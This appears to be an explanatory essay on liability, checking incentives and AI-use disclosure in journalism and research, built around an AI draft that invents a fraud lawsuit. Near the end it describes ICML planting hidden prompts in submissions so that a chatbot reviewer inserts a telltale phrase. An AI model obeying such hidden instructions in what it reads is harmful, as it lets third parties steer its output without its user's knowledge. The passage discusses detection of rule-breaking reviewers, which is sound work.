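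Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus to people who catch them. If the newspaper planted an error in 5% of drafts, a $400 bonus would again lead the editor to spend seven minutes checking, however accurate the tool had become. The newspaper would pay about $15 a draft on average, and could recover some of that through a lower basic wage. Yin and colleagues apply the method to data labelling, where a missed test does little damage. A newspaper would have to be certain of removing every planted error before publication, because one left in could lead to a lawsuit. Old AI mistakes that have already been corrected might make more realistic tests.

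As a fourth approach, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing liability on whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. For the invented fraud suit, that is the newspaper, which had the court records and could have searched the index before publishing. For errors in general, it may be the vendor, because one improvement to the tool helps every customer. Halving the error rate would save editors about $3.50 of checking per draft, or $3.5 million a month across a million drafts. The vendor should make that improvement if it costs less than the checking it saves. The two answers are compatible, but a court deciding one case will notice the newspaper's failure to search much more easily than the vendor's failure to improve the tool.

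### Penalties larger than anyone can pay

If people trace only one error in five, a penalty equal to the harm is too small to make the editor act as though every error came to light. For $40,000 of harm, the penalty would have to be $200,000. American libel law mostly rules this out for an ordinary careless mistake on a matter of public concern, since *Gertz* allows punitive damages only with proof of actual malice. Contracts leave little more room for such a penalty. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, notes that American law limits agreed penalties to compensation, while English courts since 2015 have allowed more if the sum is proportionate to a legitimate interest.

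An editor probably couldn't pay $200,000. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986 that people whose assets are smaller than the harm they might do have too little reason to be careful, because they can't lose more than they own. An editor with $10,000 to lose and a one-in-five chance of being caught stops checking after 15 minutes, however large the judgment. This is a strong argument for making the publisher pay, as defamation law already does even when the writer is a freelancer.

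Some publishers are also too poor to pay damages, or can disappear, as BNN did. Insurance can cover the damages, but Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, describes how exclusions for generative AI introduced in January 2026 can leave a business to cover its promises from its own capital. Insurance also weakens the incentive to check unless the insurer monitors the work. An insurer could, for example, ask how many articles each editor approves and charge publishers with higher quotas a higher premium.

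Raising d, the chance of tracing an error, is often easier than raising the fine. If a newspaper keeps every draft with a record of who approved it and makes it easy to complain, d might rise from one in five to two in five. That has the same effect on the editor as doubling the fine.

### What the vendor pays

AI vendors currently pay very little when a newspaper prints false statements written by their systems, since indemnities like OpenAI's and Anthropic's have not covered defamation. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers who were sued for copyright infringement over its AI's output. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) suggests that such a promise can attract customers and commit the vendor to avoiding infringement, because the vendor will pay for its own failures. The same reasoning would apply if a vendor offered an indemnity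 for libel.

The European Union's new product liability rules offer the contractor less than they seem to. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable even when they are not at fault. It counts AI systems as products, even when customers use them over the internet, and treats their developers as manufacturers. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Bauer adds that it gives claimants rights to evidence and lets courts presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove.

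But the directive compensates people for death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of data. It doesn't cover damage to reputation as such. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the rules, say that pure economic loss does not trigger liability by itself, and a contractor who loses customers has suffered that kind of loss. A contracting company can't claim at all, because the directive protects only natural persons.

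A contractor who became clinically depressed after the story might have a stronger claim, because personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. The vendor would reply that the story, not its software, caused the illness. Under the recitals, information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. The courts will have to decide whether a sentence that an AI system composes is information or a defect in the software. The directive does not affect national defamation law.

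The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims involving AI, but withdrew it in February 2025. In the October 2026 podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left. Later that month, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back. One Green member argued that nobody considers a dangerous product innovative, using a phone charger that explodes as an example.

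### Should vendors pay more?

Two recent economic models give different answers, mainly because they make different assumptions about what customers know. In *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025), a vendor chooses its system's accuracy and price, and a user then decides how much effort to put into judging the case. If the user understands how accurate the system is, making the user fully liable is best. The user then takes enough care and will pay more for a system that reduces expected damages, so the vendor gains from improving it even though nobody can sue the vendor.

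That no longer holds when the user trusts the system too much. The user then makes too little effort even when fully liable, and the vendor can take advantage of the mistake. Shifting some liability to the vendor may help, sometimes by making the system less accurate. If users exaggerate the value of each improvement, the vendor makes the system more accurate than is worth paying for. Liability can lead the vendor to cut back, and users then take more care. The user's effort in this model goes into working out what is at stake, which is only loosely like looking up a lawsuit.

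De Chiara and colleagues assume that customers can't see how much the vendor has invested in accuracy. Customers therefore won't pay more for improvements, and a vendor that isn't liable won't make any. Making the vendor liable gives it a reason to invest but distorts checking, usually by giving the user less reason to check. They conclude that users should bear the liability only if this gets them to check, and that the vendor should be liable once the technology is good enough to use unchecked.

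The newspaper model gives a similar result. If a vendor agrees to pay half of any libel award, the editor checks less and twice as many errors get into print. The vendor may respond by halving the tool's error rate, but the editor then checks even less, so the number of printed errors stays at the higher level. Society may still benefit, because the cost of time and harm falls from $35 to $33 a draft, not counting what the vendor spent. The number of printed errors drops below its original level only if fewer than one draft in 8,000 needs correcting.

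A newspaper can find out that 5% of its tool's drafts are faulty by carefully checking a few hundred of them. Showing that a tool is safe to use unchecked is much harder. By the rule of thumb in *Counting the Bandages*, the newspaper would have to check about 24,000 drafts and find no harmful errors before it could be 95% confident that their rate was below one in 8,000. Vendors change their models far more often than a local paper could repeat that test. So for very accurate tools, De Chiara and colleagues' assumption seems the more realistic one.

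They also consider a compromise in which the vendor pays only if the user checked the output. In the contractor story, the vendor might cover a libel award if the newspaper could show that its editor had searched the court's index and recorded the results. The editor would still have a strong reason to check, and the vendor would pay for errors that an honest search missed. But the newspaper would have to be able to prove in court that the search took place.

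### Experiments on responsibility and effort

Telling people that they are fully responsible may not be enough to make them more accurate. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, ran an experiment with 96 Chinese physicians in the winter of 2025–26. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from ChatGPT, and could then change the diagnosis if it differed from the advice. One group read that they were fully responsible for the result, and another read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. A third group saw reminders of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, and a control group saw no messages about responsibility.

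The fully responsible physicians were right in 59.6% of cases, almost the same as the control group's 59.2%. Those who shared responsibility were right in 49.6%, although with 24 people in each group the difference from the control group could be due to chance. The physicians who got reminders did best, at 71.7%.

Holmstrom's argument would predict the lower score under shared responsibility, but Liu and Wu did not measure whether those physicians felt less responsible. Nobody faced a real penalty, so the experiment tests the effect of a statement about responsibility, not the effect of liability. The reminders would also be hard to copy in a newsroom, because the physicians had made their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's, whereas an editor who has never heard of the contractor has no opinion for the draft to contradict.

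*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. That is sensible if the confidence is justified, but an AI draft states an invented lawsuit as firmly as a real one.

Effort may also fall suddenly. In the model, an editor checks a little less each time the risk falls, but the AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* checked nearly everything or nothing. Their instructions weighed lookups against missed errors so that a full check was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty. When told that 2% were faulty, three-quarters of the reviewers looked up nothing. When told 10%, they looked up every figure. People may apply such a trade-off less literally, but if a newspaper slightly relaxes its penalties, some editors could stop checking altogether.

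### What heavy penalties cost

In the model, a penalty that is too heavy does much less damage than one that is too light. An editor who expects to pay ten times the harm checks for 41 minutes instead of 30, which wastes about $7 a draft. An editor who expects to pay a tenth of the harm costs society $33 a draft. On those figures, a legislature unsure of the right penalty should choose a high one. But the model leaves out several things an editor can do besides checking, and some of them are worse than spending an extra 11 minutes on a draft.

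An editor who faces a penalty may hide the mistake. For example, an editor who discovers the invented lawsuit the day after publication might face a $40,000 penalty if anyone traces it. If the chance of discovery is one in five, saying nothing has an expected cost of $8,000, while admitting the error costs the full $40,000. Lawyers who have filed invented citations face a similar temptation, and some have hidden their errors. A newspaper could reduce the penalty to just under $8,000 for editors who report their own errors. Editors would still have almost the same reason to check before publication, because an error would cost them about $8,000 on average whether they reported it or hid it. The contractor would also get a correction sooner. The reduction has to apply to discipline at work, because the newspaper can't reduce what it owes the contractor.

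Liability can also lead editors to avoid a useful tool. Editors who face three times the penalty for an AI's error as for a reporter's will prefer the reporter's drafts even if they contain twice as many mistakes. Moving liability to the vendor doesn't always solve this. De Chiara and colleagues found that experts with a reputation to protect may then refuse to use AI at all, because they foresee that they won't bother to check it and will look bad when it fails.

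Workers sometimes risk blame whether they use a tool or ignore it. An essay in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology describes social workers whose agencies use predictive algorithms. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the algorithm and a tragedy follows, or for discrimination if they follow it and it discriminates. A worker in this position will tend to choose whichever option is easier to defend afterwards, which may not be better for the family.

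Finally, an editor can drop the story. If the contractor did defraud customers, an accurate report would save other people money, but they wouldn't pay the newspaper for it. A publisher that pays for all the harm from its mistakes but collects only a little of the benefit from its accurate stories will drop some stories worth printing. It is most likely to drop the accusations that take longest to check.

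## What happens when AI use must be disclosed

An editor who fears the blame for an AI error can avoid some of it by never mentioning the AI. Disclosure rules exist to prevent that, but they ask for different things. A rule can require a publisher to say that it used AI, to say what the AI did, or to say who vouches for the result. Above the contractor story, the three statements might read:

1. "We used AI to produce this article."
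2. "An AI system drafted this article from court records, and an editor revised the wording."
3. "Our courts editor found the lawsuit in the county index, under the case number below, and answers for this story."

The newspaper could truthfully print either of the first two statements with a story about an invented fraud suit. "We used AI" would also be true if the system had only corrected punctuation. The description of the drafting is more useful, and a suspicious reader might notice that it doesn't mention checking. But the newspaper couldn't honestly print the third statement, because anyone who looked for the case number would have found that there was no case. Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act in effect lets a publisher omit the first statement if it has done the checking described in the third.

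### What an honest label costs

People who disclose that they used AI usually lose some trust. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and trust fell in every one. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed the output. Even participants who often used AI trusted people less after they disclosed using it.

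To find out why disclosing AI use lowers trust, Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse whose managing director had just dismissed a colleague by letter. Some saw that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, and they trusted the director less than the others did, by about half a standard deviation. They also rated the director as less committed and less authentic, and the director's working methods as less typical. Schilke and Reimann think that the methods seeming less typical made the director seem less committed and less authentic, which then reduced trust. Their data fit that order, but the experiment varied only the disclosure, so it can't establish each step. People may also care more about human effort in a dismissal letter than in a report of a lawsuit.

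Labels on news seem to do less damage. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a mid-2024 experiment in which 3,861 British adults saw an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half, the article ended with a line saying that ChatGPT had generated the report. Those readers rated its accuracy 0.163 points lower on a five-point scale and were less interested in the policy, but the label did not significantly change their support for it or their general worry about misinformation. The sample was random, so the result is a better guide to the British public than most experiments of this kind. The label did less harm among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI. The penalty may therefore shrink as people get used to the technology, although Schilke and Reimann's findings on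 frequent users are a reason for doubt.

More detailed disclosure can reduce readers' trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had people read 12 short articles on politics and lifestyle, all produced with ChatGPT. Everyone began with unlabelled articles. One group then saw one-line labels, and another saw detailed labels that described the AI's role, said that a journalist had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. After each session, participants said whether they would subscribe to the outlet. They could also ask to see each article's source.

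| Label | Would subscribe | Asked to see the source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 31% |
| One line | 44% | 42% |
| Detailed | 28% | 46% |

Ratings of the articles' fairness and accuracy fell only for lifestyle articles with detailed labels. Even so, 22 of the 34 participants in the analysis preferred the detailed version. The experiment was small, and subscriptions fell by a statistically significant amount only when articles largely written by AI had detailed labels. The unlabelled articles always came first, so boredom may explain some of the difference. The researchers excluded six more people who had not noticed or read a label in at least one session, despite instructions to read it.

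Participants who asked for the source more often cited interest in the topic than distrust. Asking showed them only the original outlet's logo and headline. To check the contractor story, a reader would need to search a court index, and few readers would do that because of a label.

Some of the distrust is fair, since Russell and colleagues found far more hallucinations in the newspaper articles that their detector had flagged than in the others. But readers can't tell from "We used AI" whether an editor spent half an hour verifying the draft or two minutes approving it. If a newspaper loses the same amount of trust either way, the label gives it no reason to check its drafts.

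### Why people keep quiet

Journalists may reasonably conclude that saying nothing about using AI is safer. Ye describes *Can GenAI Move from Individual Use to Collaborative Work?* (Xiao and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of managers, editors and front-line journalists in Chinese newsrooms. They widely used AI to draft, summarise, translate and polish text, but mostly in private. Many were reluctant to discuss it with colleagues, who might see it as a sign of laziness or weak editorial standards. Ye calls the result a "dark forest of effort", in which workers hide how they work and see only other people's finished products. Interviews can't establish how common this is elsewhere.

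Suppose a writer loses an amount of trust D by admitting AI use and E if somebody else exposes it, and that the chance of exposure is q. Hiding it then loses the writer qE on average, which is less than D whenever q is below D/E. Schilke and Reimann found that E is larger than D, since trust fell furthest when a third party revealed the use. If E is twice D, writers still lose less trust on average by hiding AI use until the chance of exposure reaches one in two. Most writers who hide their use lose no trust, because nobody exposes them. American newspapers behave as if the chance of exposure were low, since hardly any of the flagged articles that Russell and colleagues examined by hand disclosed the use of AI.

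Schilke and Reimann's essay *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (University of Arizona, 2025) discusses three things an organisation could do about this. It could leave disclosure to each worker, which doesn't change the calculation. It could make disclosure compulsory and enforce it with AI detectors, which raises the chance of exposure (q). Or it could treat AI use as normal and legitimate, which lowers the loss from disclosing (D). The third option has an advantage they don't mention. It avoids false alarms from detectors, which could make a reporter suffer the loss from exposure (E) without having used AI.

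Concealing AI use also affects checking, because neither the desk editor nor the reader knows about it. In the model of checking time, an editor who underestimates the risk of an error stops checking too soon, and an editor who mistakes an AI draft for a reporter's own work could easily do this. The editor might also check the wrong things, such as the spelling of the contractor's name rather than whether the lawsuit exists, because reporters rarely invent lawsuits.

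Disclosure to the desk editor and disclosure to readers therefore need separate rules. A newspaper could require reporters to tell the desk which passages came from an AI system, and decide later what to tell readers. Ye argues that workers need a way to disclose AI use without immediate punishment. That protection should cover using AI but not failing to check its output. Telling the editor that AI drafted the fourth paragraph helps if the reporter does it before publication, but it is only an excuse if the reporter waits until the contractor calls.

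### Signing a text that feels like someone else's

Some people don't disclose AI use even when little is at stake. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) had 30 people each publish four postcards on a website. Participants wrote one themselves, edited an AI text for another, chose among AI texts for a third, and used an AI text unchanged for the last. They tended to say that the AI texts belonged to the AI, but only six or seven of the 30 mentioned AI in the "author" box on any given postcard. One participant objected to mandatory labels, saying "People would feel offended if they thought I couldn't be bothered".

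In a second study, 96 people received ready-made postcards, supposedly from an AI system or from a human ghostwriter called Sasha. This time they picked the authors from a list that included both. The AI was credited by 71 people and the ghostwriter by 79. Credit was far more common than in the first study. Seeing AI on the list probably helped, although the studies differed in other ways. Newsrooms could easily try this by adding an AI box to the form that reporters use to file a story.

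The effect is a problem for anyone who treats a signature as evidence that the signer checked the text. Someone who feels that a draft belongs to the machine may feel the same about its factual claims and still sign it. Draxler and colleagues didn't test this, and the postcards in their study contained little to verify. They found that people who felt more in control of a text also felt more ownership of it, but participants who could edit an AI text did not claim significantly more ownership than those who couldn't. Letting the editor of the contractor story polish the sentences may therefore do little to make the editor feel that the claim about the fraud suit is their own.

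### Describing what the AI did

The form could also ask what the AI was used for. Scientific journals already use a scheme called CRediT to record who devised a study's methods, who wrote the first draft, and who reviewed and edited it. CRediT was made for people, but *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) compares several newer schemes that cover machines. One called AID has authors name the tool and list its uses under headings such as data analysis or translation. GAIDeT is meant to replace vague statements such as "ChatGPT was used to improve clarity" with precise ones. DAISY is a form that asks authors about their use of AI step by step, and a trial suggested that it can produce more complete statements without making authors uncomfortable.

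Xexéo's own scheme can describe a single paragraph. It has three basic facets (Form, Generation and Evaluation) and three optional ones (Intent, Control and Traceability). The facets are separate because one doesn't predict another. A person may thoroughly review a paragraph that AI generated, and a newsroom may keep every prompt for a paragraph that nobody evaluated. Under the scheme, as under the COPE and ICMJE rules, the human authors stay responsible for all of the text.

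In the contractor story, the entry for the paragraph about the fraud suit would show that an AI system generated it, that an editor reworded it, and that nobody evaluated it against the court's index. Few editors would publish an accusation of fraud after recording that nobody had evaluated it. So the scheme might be more useful as a checklist before publication than as information for readers afterwards, though a rushed editor could still type "evaluated" without looking. Xexéo demonstrates the scheme on the text of the position paper itself and reports no trial with readers or editors.

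Paragraph-by-paragraph notes would also be a burden. Xexéo cites Resnik and Hosseini, who would require disclosure only when the use of AI is intentional, significant and relevant to judging the work. Readers may not want all the detail at once. In a study by Prajod and colleagues, six participants expected people to skip long disclosures, and some compared them to cookie notices. Fifteen participants suggested designs such as a short label that opens to show more.

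Imteyaz and colleagues doubt that even a complete record would settle who is accountable. For a workshop in October 2026, they planned to give groups a finished report, its drafts and a log of every exchange with an AI agent. The groups would then say who had the central idea, whose view won when two people disagreed, and who should be accountable if the main claim was wrong. Imteyaz and colleagues predicted that the log would not answer these questions definitively. They were probably right about these questions, but they chose them and were building the materials themselves.

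A log would be more useful for the contractor story. It could show that the fraud suit first appeared in the AI system's draft and not in the reporter's notes, which is what the desk editor needs to know first. (Imteyaz and colleagues end their own proposal with a contribution statement. It says that people made the thematic decisions and that Claude and Grammarly helped with the language.)

### How the Linux kernel lost its AI tag

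The maintainers of the Linux kernel, who decide which changes to accept into the core of the Linux operating system, tried to record AI help and human responsibility separately. A contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to a change to certify the right to submit the code under the project's licence. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the AI rule to a 2025 meeting of maintainers. One of them, Sasha Levin, promised to write down the consensus but did not commit to enforcing it.

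The resulting rule came out with Linux 7.0, in the kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*. Contributors who had used AI were to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and the model. AI agents could not add a "Signed-off-by" line. The human submitter had to review all the AI-generated code, add that line, and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

The project kept the sign-off rule but not the tag. On 1 July 2026, Brauner (2026) proposed replacing the model's name in the tag with "LLM", short for large language model, because the names gave software companies free advertising. Brauner added in the covering message that at least one maintainer was already deleting the tags. The next day, Jeff Layton proposed dropping the requirement altogether because not everyone followed it and it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information (cited in Pinchart, 2026). Greg Kroah-Hartman,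 one of the most senior maintainers, disagreed and replied, "Then let's move to get people to follow it" (quoted in Koolstra, 2026). Kroah-Hartman didn't mind which name people used as long as there was a signal.

For a while the Linux kernel documentation used Brauner's shorter tag. In October the maintainers decided to drop the requirement, as Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report by the Linux news site LWN that maintainers "still want to know about how a patch was created". They would rather read this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of changes, than keep it in the permanent changelog. The information now goes to the people who check the code.

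The blogger complains that if serious defects turn up later, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code caused them. That is a real loss, especially for anyone measuring how reliable AI code is over time. The blogger also argues that mixing unmarked AI code with human code will make the kernel's licence unenforceable in America. This goes too far, because copyright still covers the code people wrote, though it may become harder to prove which code that is.

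The current Linux kernel documentation also requires a disclosure that may be more useful than the tag. When an AI assistant finds a bug and writes a fix, it must say explicitly if it could not reproduce the bug or test the fix. The stated reason is that maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". A maintainer who doubts that a test took place can run it again, whereas a missing AI tag is hard to detect. A newsroom could adopt the same rule by making every AI draft list its unchecked claims. Nobody seems to have measured whether either rule has improved the code. The best evidence of how the tag worked is Layton's complaint that people ignored it.

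### Explaining the work or catching the machine

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors and reviewers use AI but requires each paper to have a video in which an author explains the work. This rule applies whether or not anyone discloses AI use. The program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are also public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

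Unlike a tag, a video shows that at least one named person can explain the paper. The test is far from perfect, because the author could read out a script that an AI system wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording to ask why one step follows from another. A short live interview would be harder to fake, but it would take up reviewers' time.

Asking people to explain their work is a better test in mathematics than in news. Explaining a proof step by step partly checks it, because a gap is likely to show. But an editor could explain the invented fraud suit fluently on camera, because a false story can still be easy to follow. The equivalent test in a newsroom is to ask for the case number.

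Submissions to STOC rose despite its rules. The conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 papers in November 2026, about twice as many as at earlier editions. There might have been more without the video requirement and the limit of five. It is not yet known whether the authors understand their papers any better.

ICML, the machine-learning conference whose approach Ye criticises, relied on detection to enforce its ban on AI use by some peer reviewers. It used hidden prompts, presumably instructions that a human reader doesn't notice but a chatbot may follow, for example by including a particular phrase in its answer. The conference rejected hundreds of submissions over apparent violations.

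That is a severe penalty, and for some reviewers it makes concealing AI use not worth the risk. But the trap mainly catches reviewers who give the whole paper to a chatbot and submit its answer without much thought. Those who rewrite the answer or spot the odd phrase will probably not be caught. The trap is therefore a crude test of carelessness, which may be a better target than AI use itself. It doesn't help with permitted uses, since a reviewer allowed to polish with AI could tidy the wording of a judgment no one has taken responsibility for without breaking the ban.

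The rejections show that reviewers who broke the rule ran a real risk, but not that reviews improved. Reviewers might respond by reading papers themselves or by hiding their chatbot use better, and finding out which would require comparing the quality of reviews before and after the penalties. Similarly, a newspaper that ran every story through a detector might discover that AI had drafted the contractor story, but someone would still have to search the court's index to learn that the fraud suit didn't exist.
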